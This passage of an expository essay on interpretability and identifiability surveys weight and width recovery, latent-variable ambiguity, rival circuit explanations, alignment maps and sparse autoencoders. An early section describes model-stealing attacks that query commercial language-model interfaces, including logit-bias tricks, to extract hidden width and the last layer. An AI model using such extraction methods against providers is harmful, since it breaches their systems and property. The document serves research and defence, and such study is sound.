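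Zhang and Bölcskei describe all such coincidences by translating each network into a formula in a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1. Apart from certain degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function exactly when one formula can be turned into the other using the axioms of that logic. This gives the complete equivalence class for ReLU networks, but the class is very large and its members can have quite different structures.

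A real observer also sees only finitely many outputs. Suppose a ReLU unit becomes active only when x exceeds 1,000. Someone who tests inputs between −100 and 100 will not detect it, however precise the measurements. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) addresses when a finite set of samples is enough.

Researchers have written programs that recover the weights of some ReLU networks by querying them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, explain why these methods do not scale to commercial language models. The methods rely on changing an input slightly and measuring the change in the output, but a language model's input consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed slightly. Language models also contain components that the methods can't handle, such as attention, and are orders of magnitude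 larger than any network whose weights have been recovered this way.

### Reading a model's width from its outputs

A language model's outputs can still reveal something about its inside. The model's last step computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the tokens' probabilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the same list of hidden numbers. The length of this list, called the model's width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. One version of the open model LLaMA, for example, computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 hidden numbers.

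A model with two hidden numbers, p and q, and a vocabulary of four tokens might give those tokens the scores p, q, p + q and p − q.

| Prompt | Hidden numbers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, −1 |
| Second | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 2 |
| Third | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 10, 0 |

An observer who sees only the scores can notice that the third list is twice the first plus the second. The list for every further prompt will also be a combination of the first two, although four unrelated scores could vary in four independent ways. The table of scores therefore has rank 2, and its rank cannot exceed the model's width.

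The scores alone therefore prove only that the width is at least 2. To conclude that it is exactly 2, the observer has to assume that the model uses its full width. Carlini and colleagues found this assumption reliable in five of the six open models they tested, where their estimate was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated a width of 757 instead of the actual 768, and they traced the difference to the model itself, which in effect uses only 757 dimensions. The method thus measures how many dimensions the model uses, which may differ from the number its engineers chose.

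In 2024 the same team applied the method to commercial models. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only a few top tokens, but users could raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and the researchers used this to reconstruct the full lists of probabilities. They found that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the whole last layer of both, up to a linear transformation, for under $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

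OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the method harder to use. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by 2026 most commercial providers showed only the probability of the token the model produced. Their own method still works under this restriction, though less well. It uses odd prompts that make the next token very unpredictable, and samples each repeatedly until many prompts have produced the same set of tokens. On 32 open models, its width estimates were off by 23% on average and exact for four. It typically needed hundreds of billions of tokens per model.

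Ellis and colleagues also estimate a model's depth from how long it takes to respond. Response times depend on the hardware as well as the model, so this method uses more than the model's outputs. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates the number of weights from how well a model completes sentences from widely circulated texts, without needing any probabilities. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes that providers alter the scores slightly so that nobody can estimate their rank accurately.

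None of these methods determines the individual hidden numbers. If the small model stored s = p + q and t = p − q instead of p and q, its last layer could compute the four scores as (s + t)/2, (s − t)/2, s and t, and every output would be the same. Carlini and colleagues prove that nobody could recover the last layer of a network with the usual kind of internal connections exactly from its scores.

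### Hidden causes of data

A similar ambiguity arises when a program has to discover the causes behind a set of data. Suppose the photographs in a collection all show the same square and differ only in the square's position and brightness. Position and brightness are then the hidden causes of the differences, which researchers call latent variables. A program that learns one variable for position and another for brightness from unlabelled pictures has achieved unsupervised disentanglement.

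Suppose position and brightness vary independently and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Call them z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>, and define two mixtures:

u = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and v = (z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>)/√2

If z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> are the coordinates of a point on a plane, u and v are its coordinates along axes rotated 45° from the original ones. The points are spread the same way in every direction, so u and v are also independent and normal with variance 1. A program could treat u and v as the basic variables, calculate position and brightness from them, and generate exactly the same range of pictures. More photographs would not help decide between the two accounts, since both predict the same collection.

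Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that the problem does not depend on the normal distribution. One can stretch each independent variable until it is normal, rotate the variables together and then undo the stretching. The new variables are also independent and fit the data equally well, but they mix the old ones. Joshi and colleagues cite this result and an earlier one by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) as proof that a program cannot recover latent variables from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

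One such assumption is that the true variables are independent in each of several environments. Suppose brightness varies twice as widely on a second day, so its variance is 4, while everything else stays the same. Brightness and position are still independent, but u and v now have a correlation of −0.6 if z<sub>1</sub> is position. If the program assumes independence on both days, it can reject u and v, as well as any other rotation that does more than reorder the variables or flip their signs.

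Correlations over time can also rule out the mixtures. Suppose the photographs are frames of a film in which brightness changes slowly (a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next) and position changes quickly (a correlation of 0.1). Brightness in one frame is then uncorrelated with position in the next, but u in one frame has a correlation of −0.4 with v in the next. A program that assumes each true variable depends only on its own past can therefore reject u and v. Both examples consider only rotations, and ruling out more complicated mixtures takes stronger assumptions.

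Interventions help more directly. If somebody changes only the lamp, just one of the original variables changes, but u and v both change. Joshi and colleagues say that identifying latent variables typically requires data gathered under several interventions. They describe the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of examples that differ in a few unknown respects and provably recovers whatever varies, up to order and scale. But if the sentiment and topic of a text always change together, the method cannot separate them.

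In the photographs, position and brightness can plausibly be called the true variables because somebody moved the square and set the lamp. Interpretability researchers have no such record for a language model's activations. Joshi and colleagues point out that, without true concept labels to check against, researchers have to ask whether a proof's assumptions hold for the model and its data. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. Whether that assumption is enough to identify the model's own features is a separate question.

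### Language models that make the same predictions

Suppose two language models give exactly the same probabilities for every prompt. How similar must they be inside? *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), which builds on work by Roeder and colleagues, gives a theorem about their final hidden states. The proof is short. Let h be the first model's final hidden state for some prompt, and let w<sub>A</sub> and w<sub>B</sub> be the lists of weights that it uses to score tokens A and B. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is the difference between the two scores, h · (w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>). Write h′ and w′ for the same things in the second model. Because the models agree,

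h · (w<sub>A</sub> − w<sub>B</sub>) = h′ · (w′<sub>A</sub> − w′<sub>B</sub>)

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If the models have the same width and their tokens are varied enough, there are as many independent equations as entries in h, so we can solve for h. The solution has the form h = Mh′, where the matrix M is the same for every prompt. The final hidden states of the two models are therefore the same up to an invertible linear map.

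This settles some questions that seem to require looking inside the models. If a linear probe can recover a property of the text from the first model's final hidden state, a suitably transformed probe can recover it equally well from the second's. The theorem doesn't determine what each hidden number does, or the angles between directions, since a linear map can take two perpendicular directions to directions only 6° apart. Knowing more about a model's design can narrow the ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues show that the last layer of a typical language model can in principle be recovered up to rotations and reflections, which preserve angles, although they have no efficient way to do it.

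Real models never agree perfectly, and near-agreement in outputs doesn't guarantee similar hidden states. The 2025 paper constructs two models whose output distributions are almost the same by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, but whose hidden states are very dissimilar. This measure gives little weight to improbable tokens, so two models can appear to match even when they score those tokens quite differently. Comparing the scores themselves, called logits, is a stricter test. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) cites a paper by Nielsen and colleagues from the same year whose title gives a more hopeful result, "Logit distance bounds representational similarity".

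*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) mentions an extension by Marconato and colleagues (2025) in which the linear match holds within part of the hidden space, so the two models can differ in width. The 2026 paper adds a result for any layer, showing that how tightly the outputs constrain an inner layer depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze the differences between activations. If the later layers map two quite different activations to nearly the same output, we cannot tell from the output which of them occurred.

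The theorem also fails if the last layer ignores some direction of the hidden state. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that the hidden state of a model with ideal token probabilities can still vary freely in such directions. This variation doesn't affect next-token predictions, so testing them would not detect it, but it can matter in designs that feed the hidden state back into the model as a kind of continuous thought.

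### What recovered weights would not explain

Each of these inferences depends on knowing something about the model's design. With that knowledge, researchers can use outputs to work out the width a language model uses, its final hidden states up to a linear map and, in small idealised networks, every weight up to the order of the neurons and their sign or scale. But the proofs about language models don't show which directions in the hidden state correspond to separate steps or concepts, which is usually what researchers want to know when they ask how a model works.

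Someone who recovers all of a network's weights may still be unable to interpret it. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2021) gives conditions under which a deep ReLU network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. The paper claims that being able to recover the weights guarantees that the features in the network's inner layers "can be interpreted". Uniqueness does help, because if only one arrangement of units can produce a function, a correct account of what each unit does will hold for every network of that design that computes the function. But every such account may be too long to understand.

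A tanh network with half a million units and random weights will almost certainly meet Sussmann's conditions, so its function fixes its weights up to order and sign. The function therefore identifies the total ground. But as with the coin tosses, there is almost certainly no compact ground to find, because no description of the weights is much shorter than the full list.

If an outsider somehow worked out every weight of Claude 3.5 Haiku from its replies, they would have the same weights that Anthropic's researchers had before finding the character count. They would still have to look for the count, and might find that several different circuits or algorithms fit those weights.

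## Rival mechanisms that fit the same network equally well

Researchers who know every weight of a network can still have several incompatible explanations of what it does. Evidence underdetermines an explanation when it fits an incompatible rival equally well. This problem is more serious if no further evidence could separate the rivals, or if there are rivals nobody has thought of.

### Temporary, permanent and unconceived rivals

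Some rival mechanisms fit equally well only until someone runs an experiment that distinguishes them. The two small networks that return the larger of two numbers give identical outputs, but they respond differently if someone holds the unit that receives b − a at 0.

Other ties may be permanent. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same result for every experiment. Philosophers disagree about whether such formulations are rival theories or one theory in two notations. The same doubt came up about the network whose inner value could stand for the characters used or the characters left.

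A further kind of rival is a theory that nobody has thought of yet, which the philosopher Kyle Stanford discusses in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists usually support a theory by eliminating its competitors, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered, and Stanford argues that it often was not. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the offspring. He did not consider that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, though this fitted his evidence at least as well. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. Critics reply that communities of scientists now search for alternatives more thoroughly than Darwin could alone.

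Interpretability researchers have reason to take Stanford's worry seriously. Méloux and colleagues point out that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test against a network, and in earlier work researchers proposed a few by hand. In a very small network, however, a computer can list every explanation of a given type, so no explanation of that type remains unconceived.

### Anderson's mimicry argument

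Psychologists faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether mental images are more like pictures or more like sentences. John R. Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone could not settle the question. A theory of thinking has to specify both a representation and a process that operates on it, and a suitable change to the process can make up for any change to the representation.

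Suppose one theory represents a thing as r and applies a process P to it. A rival represents the same thing as f(r), where f never gives two different things the same representation. The rival can then use the process

P*(s) = f(P(f<sup>−1</sup>(s)))

which translates s back into the first theory's representation, applies P and translates the result forward again. The two theories predict the same behaviour in every situation.

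For example, one calculator stores 4 and 8 and multiplies them to get 32. Another stores each number as an exponent of 2, so it holds 2 and 3, adds them to get 5, and computes 2<sup>5</sup> to display 32. Nobody who sees only the answers can tell whether a calculator multiplies numbers or adds exponents.

Zenon Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that a theory should also predict how long people take to solve different problems. With the methods taught in school, multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes about a hundred single-digit steps, while adding them takes about ten. Anderson had anticipated this reply. A defender of the mimic can suppose that it does all its translating in one fast step, but this extra assumption would need its own support.

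Timing helps even less with a language model, because it does nearly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the question. Errors may be more useful, and Williams and colleagues recommend looking for signs of particular algorithms in edge cases and patterns of breakdown. For instance, a single copy of the pizza algorithm should fail on numbers that lie opposite each other on the clock, while a network using the clock algorithm should not.

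One could also reply that the mimic has no content of its own, because its process is defined in terms of the original theory's process. This reply is fair when P* is only a chain of translations, but sometimes the chain simplifies into something natural, as it does with the exponents.

Anderson accepted that physiological evidence might succeed where behaviour fails, and researchers can get equivalent evidence from a network by intervening on it. If someone adds 1 to the first stored value, the multiplying calculator computes 5 × 8 = 40, while the other adds 3 and 3 and displays 64. This settles the question only if everyone agrees which part of the machine holds the stored value and how to read it. Someone free to choose any reading can still describe the second calculator as a multiplier that stores its numbers in an unusual way.

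### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

On a simple view that the philosopher Hilary Putnam once held, a physical system implements a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the two sequences match. In 1988 Putnam argued that, on this view, nearly any physical system implements any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to fixed rules.

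A rock can illustrate his argument. At four successive moments, the rock is in physical states p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, p<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub>, which all differ slightly because its surroundings keep changing it. Suppose an automaton's program runs through the states ON, OFF, ON, OFF. If we define ON as "p<sub>1</sub> or p<sub>3</sub>" and OFF as "p<sub>2</sub> or p<sub>4</sub>", the rock has run that program. Under other definitions, it has run any other four-step program.

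David Chalmers replied that a genuine implementation has to support counterfactuals, while Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A real traffic light would go from ON to OFF whenever it was ON, even in situations that never arose. We can't tell from the definition of ON as "p<sub>1</sub> or p<sub>3</sub>" what the rock would have done if it had started a degree warmer.

Chalmers also showed that this requirement is not enough. A rock that contains a reliable clock and a dial has a definite next state for every combination of time and dial setting, yet with a clever enough mapping it still implements every automaton that takes no input. He therefore turned to automata whose state is a list of components. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) summarises his proposal as requiring that the physical system divide into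 suitable parts whose causal relations match those among the components.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can test Chalmers's requirements directly on a network, since they can put its parts into almost any state and run it. Geiger and colleagues make the requirements exact with the theory of causal abstraction. They treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as sets of variables, with a rule for computing each variable from others. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

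τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i)

In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same answer as translating and then intervening. A constructive abstraction also requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own group of units in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this requirement matters because the equation alone does not show where in the network each variable is.

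Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has four binary inputs, a, b, c and d. The proposed algorithm tests whether a = b and whether c = d, then returns "yes" if both tests gave the same result. The network's first layer has four ReLU units, which compute r(a − b), r(b − a), r(c − d) and r(d − c), where r turns negative values into 0. The first two units sum to p and the last two sum to q. The later layers compute r(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), and an output of 0 means "yes".

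The variable "a = b" corresponds to the units r(a − b) and r(b − a), and it is true when they hold equal values. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, p is 0 and q is 1, so the output is 0.01, which means "no". If a researcher then sets those two units to the values they take when a is 1 and b is 0, p and q are both 1, and the output becomes 0. The algorithm predicts this change because both of its tests are now false and therefore agree.

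But the choice of variables is still partly free. Consider a second algorithm that records whether a = b, records the final answer, and then outputs the recorded answer. Changing only its record of "a = b" leaves the output the same, whereas the same change reverses the answer in the first algorithm, which records whether a = b and whether c = d. Yet each algorithm's pair of records can be worked out from the other's, since c = d exactly when the final answer matches the truth of "a = b". Geiger and colleagues therefore count the two as translations of each other. Changing "a = b" while holding "c = d" fixed is one basic change in the first description but two simultaneous changes in the second, so the theory needs a further rule about which translations to allow.

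### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They trained small networks on logic gates and used a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers, each with three units, and one output, so it has 18 connections. Keeping or deleting each connection gives 262,144 possible combinations.

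Researchers generally look for explanations in one of two ways. In the circuit-first approach, they find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its units compute. Méloux and colleagues score a circuit by its circuit error, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit alone disagrees with the full network. They then interpret a circuit with zero error by assigning a logic gate to each unit. To do this, they choose a cut-off for each unit, count activations on one side of it as 1 and on the other as 0, and check that these values follow from those of the previous layer.

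In the algorithm-first approach, researchers start from an algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its variables. They score a placement by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations that supposedly hold a variable. Then they run the network on another input, the base, with the recorded activations pasted in, and check whether its output matches the algorithm's output when the variable's value is swapped in the same way. The IIA is the fraction of all base-source pairs for which the outputs match.

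One algorithm for XOR outputs 1 when "at least one input is 1" and "not both" are both true. With 0, 0 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, the correct XOR answer is 0 for each. But if "at least one input is 1" takes its value from the source while "not both" keeps its value from the base, both are true and the algorithm outputs 1. A network that really works this way should also output 1 after the same swap. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source to check.

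Neither approach gave a unique answer for the XOR network.

| What might have been unique | Standard | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Circuit error of 0 | 85 |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Gates consistent with activations | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | IIA of 1 | Both of the two tested |
| The algorithm's location | IIA of 1 | 159 placements for the two algorithms |

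That makes 45,543 interpreted circuits and 159 placements, most of them incompatible with one another.

The paper describes a second XOR network of the same shape in more detail, which helps explain where such numbers come from. This network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. One of the sparser circuits, with two units in each hidden layer, had 24 interpretations. One of its first-layer units has three levels of activation, depending on whether neither input is 1, exactly one is, or both are. With a cut-off of 0.321 the unit computes "neither", and with a cut-off of −0.003 it computes "not both". The other first-layer unit is ambiguous in the same way, so the two units swap roles in 12 of the 24 interpretations.

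Some of the 24 interpretations differ only about a case that never arises. For example, one second-layer unit could be computing "not both" or "neither", or it could be copying "not both". These differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which no input can produce. A researcher could force the first-layer units into that combination and check whether the second-layer unit lands above or below the cut-off. This test would remove part of the underdetermination, although one might doubt that an impossible combination tells us anything about how the network computes XOR.

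Other rivals look like the same explanation in different words. Of 56 logical formulas for XOR, four had perfect placements in this network. Two of them were "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is". These two use the same units, and each swaps the other's names for 0 and 1. Differences in placement are harder to dismiss as rewording. Two different first-layer units could each hold "at least one input is 1", so the choice between placements matters to anyone who plans to delete one of those units.

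The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because in this experiment the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's components.

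XOR may be too easy a test, since many explanations will pass a criterion with only 16 cases to check, but richer data do not remove the problem by themselves. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network of fixed size on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one gate to four, but did not fall significantly after that. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

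### Any algorithm in any network

In these searches, each variable had to correspond to particular units. Researchers who study larger models usually drop this requirement, because a model may spread a variable over many units. They look instead for an alignment map, a reversible transformation of a layer's activations after which each variable has its own coordinates. They mostly restrict the map to rotations and reflections, a type of linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They prove that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

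1. The possible inputs can be counted off one by one, as texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations would make the rest of the network produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
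5. The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if we ignore rounding, a language model with random weights almost certainly satisfies the assumption that no information is lost.

XOR with a single inner variable illustrates the proof. If we label the four inputs 1 to 4, the map turns the activations for each input into a pair of coordinates, both equal to that input's label. The network's normal states therefore become (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate is assigned to the algorithm's variable. Since it identifies the input, it also determines what the variable's value should be.

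Pasting the variable from input 4 into a run on input 1 gives (4, 1), a pair that never occurs normally. The map still has to translate this pair back into activations before the network can continue. If the algorithm requires an output of 1 here, the map translates (4, 1) into an unused pattern of activations that makes the network output 1. The assumption about outputs guarantees that infinitely many such patterns exist. Choosing one for each of the 12 mixed pairs makes the IIA perfect, and fitting a different algorithm only requires a different list of 12 patterns.

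The map is therefore a lookup table like Block's, and it performs the computation attributed to the network. It meets both of Chalmers's requirements in form, since it gives the right answers under interventions and assigns each variable its own coordinates, but those coordinates were chosen to produce the right answers.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a program could learn one. They trained small networks on a version of the two-pairs task, with lists of four numbers in place of single digits. The IIA of the algorithm that tests both pairs fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, as in earlier studies, but was nearly perfect in every layer with flexible non-linear maps. The most flexible maps scored above 80% even in networks with random weights.

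A more striking result came from tests of Pythia, a family of open language models, on indirect object identification. In this task, a model continues a text such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to" with the name "Ana". The algorithm uses one variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, down to 31 million weights.

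Some attempts failed. An algorithm that copies the first list of numbers stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small. When they trained a map for the language task on one set of names and tested it on another, the IIA was low. The maps that people can train in practice are thus less powerful than the theorem allows, but they can still find an algorithm in a model that cannot do the task.

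### Restricting or penalising the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the IIA of a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as expected if the map finds something the model learned. A flexible map had almost perfect IIA from the start of training.

But this response assumes that models store variables linearly, and some apparently don't. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A method that presupposes linear storage also can't establish that storage is linear. Sutter and colleagues report an intuition in favour of linear storage but say they cannot justify it formally.

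Linearity doesn't fully prevent spurious results either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, such a map can make it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Pure rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible linear maps, but those maps were also more likely to find such imitations.

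Another response is to allow any map but penalize its complexity. The definition of a compact ground already requires something like this, because a description of a mechanism isn't short if the mechanism works only with an enormous map. The lookup map for XOR has 12 invented entries. A lookup map for 1,000 inputs would have 999,000, while a map that follows a rule need not grow at all.

The Pythia results suggest that a map's complexity does measure something, because only a large map gave perfect alignment before training, while smaller and smaller maps were enough as training went on. Sutter and colleagues nevertheless see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. Researchers who used probes argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it.

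Researchers did develop useful controls, such as checking how well a probe can learn random labels. For an alignment map, one can train the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the model. A perfect score on the trained model means little if the untrained copy gets one too. One can also test the map on new names or words, since a lookup table cannot contain entries for inputs its maker never saw. These checks can expose a map that carries out the algorithm itself, but they don't guarantee that only one explanation will pass. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one either, and they ask why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more unit.

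### Asking for more evidence, or for less

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to pass several different tests. For example, it could have to account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) uses experience from neuroscience to support using several tests. An intervention can show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what the component computes, so researchers need other kinds of observation to narrow down its role.

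More tests eliminate some rivals. Forcing an impossible combination of gates would rule out some interpretations of the XOR circuit, and testing with new names rules out some alignment maps. But tests can conflict. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared two common ways of disabling neurons, which are to set them to zero or to replace their activations with those from another input. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Tests on a language model also can't be exhaustive. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) points out that there are too many prompts to enumerate, so even someone with the weights can test only a finite sample of interventions.

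Researchers could also give up uniqueness and ask only that an explanation help people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this. Makelov and colleagues had warned that intervening on part of a model's activations can activate a dormant pathway, so that the explanation misrepresents how the model normally works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues likewise think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different settings.

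This standard is reasonable, and stricter than it may sound, because a map that fails on new names fails at prediction. But people often want predictions about untested conditions, where rival accounts that have agreed so far may differ. Someone asking whether further training has removed a tendency or only covered it needs to know which account is true, even if both predict every current output. Giving up uniqueness matters little when the rivals agree on everything that anyone will want to do with the model, and it matters more when nobody knows yet what that will be.

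### Do large models have rival mechanisms too?

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so there are no counts to compare with those for XOR. Researchers can still look for cases where more than one explanation fits the same model, and by 2026 they had found many.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a search for circuits in GPT-2, an older language model with about 32,500 connections between its main components. After finding one circuit for indirect object identification, Chen, Jin and colleagues searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, about twice as many as random selections of those sizes would. Each circuit identifies the right name every time when everything else in the model is set to zero. The researchers then found 20 such circuits, and the set of connections common to all of them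 shrank as they found more. They also found a circuit with only three connections, and could still find another good circuit after forbidding any one of the three.

They conclude that several mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model, unlike backup components, which take over only when others fail. Their own figures cast some doubt on this. When they deleted only the first circuit's connections, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The second circuit therefore cannot simply replace the first when the first is deleted. Either the 96 shared connections are important, or the rest of the model interferes.

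A circuit's success in isolation also shows only what it can do when the rest of the model is switched off, which never happens in normal use. And a search program that can choose freely among 32,500 connections may assemble a working circuit itself, much as a flexible map can supply an algorithm that the model lacks. Running the same search on an untrained model would help show how much the search contributes.

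Two other studies suggest that the amount of non-uniqueness varies. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gave models from three families questions that require combining two facts, then tested every subset of the small group of neurons that a researcher would normally report. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found in five models that the result depends on the size of the circuit's parts. Circuits made of whole components were much the same from one example of a task to the next, but overlapped heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but changed from example to example.

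The toy results therefore carry over in part to large models. There too, passing the usual tests does not show that a circuit is the only one. It is less clear that large models contain many rival algorithms, since different sets of connections may carry out the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that points both ways. In Llama-2 7B, several pathways write the answer in parallel when the model reasons step by step. But in Gemma 2B, the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects is nearly the same in English and Spanish. A single direction in the model's activations, which tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, drives the circuit in both languages.

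## Whether the latent features found are the ones the model uses

Researchers usually describe the circuits of a large model in terms of features, such as the direction that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural. They find many of these features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) or related dictionaries. If a dictionary divided the activations in a way unrelated to the model's own workings, a circuit drawn between its entries would be misleading.

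### What "feature" can refer to

Researchers use the word "feature" for four things that don't always correspond. In the case of a French text, the word can refer to the property of being in French, a direction in a model's activations that may track that property, a dictionary entry that may point along that direction, or the writer's decision to use French, which is one of the factors that generated the text. A dictionary may lack an entry for a direction that the model uses, for example, or have an entry for one that makes no difference to the model's output.

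*What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds the same ambiguity within single papers. Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote that "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network, but also that neurons recognise "dog related features", which are features of the dog. Definitions that place features inside the network also differ. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of the activations as a feature and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question, while Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and to influence the behaviour associated with it. Any SAE finds features under the first definition, but the second requires evidence from interventions for every entry in the SAE's dictionary, because each entry has to match something that later parts of the model respond to.

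### Linear representation and superposition

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction φ in its activation space. If φ has length 1, the strength of the concept in an activation h is roughly the projection φ · h, and adding more of φ to h changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the weak version of the hypothesis, this holds for some concepts. In the strong version it holds for all of them, so every activation is approximately a sum

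h ≈ α<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + … + α<sub>m</sub>φ<sub>m</sub>

in which the directions are fixed and the strengths α depend on the input. The superposition hypothesis adds that m, the number of features, is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120° apart, for example (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The table gives the activation when different features are present at strength 1, and the projection of that activation onto each direction.

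| Features present | Activation | Projections onto 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

If the next layer turns negative values into 0, it recovers a single feature perfectly. When two features are present, it recovers only those two, at half their strength, and when all three are present, it recovers none. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions can fit many more directions, with much smaller overlaps.

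The first coordinate in this example is 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so a neuron whose activation was this coordinate would respond to all three features. Many researchers use superposition to explain why some neurons respond to unrelated things. But Lecomte and colleagues (2024), cited by Barez and colleagues, showed that such neurons can also arise in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis.

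The weak linear hypothesis has more support than the strong one. Linear probes succeed for a wide range of concepts, and researchers can often change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. The strong hypothesis has counterexamples, such as the curve that represents the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the circle on which some models arrange the days of the week. Barez and colleagues conclude that linear representation is an approximation that holds in some settings.

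### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Researchers use SAEs to undo superposition. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list z of strengths, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder, which uses the list to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>h + b<sub>enc</sub>)

ĥ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

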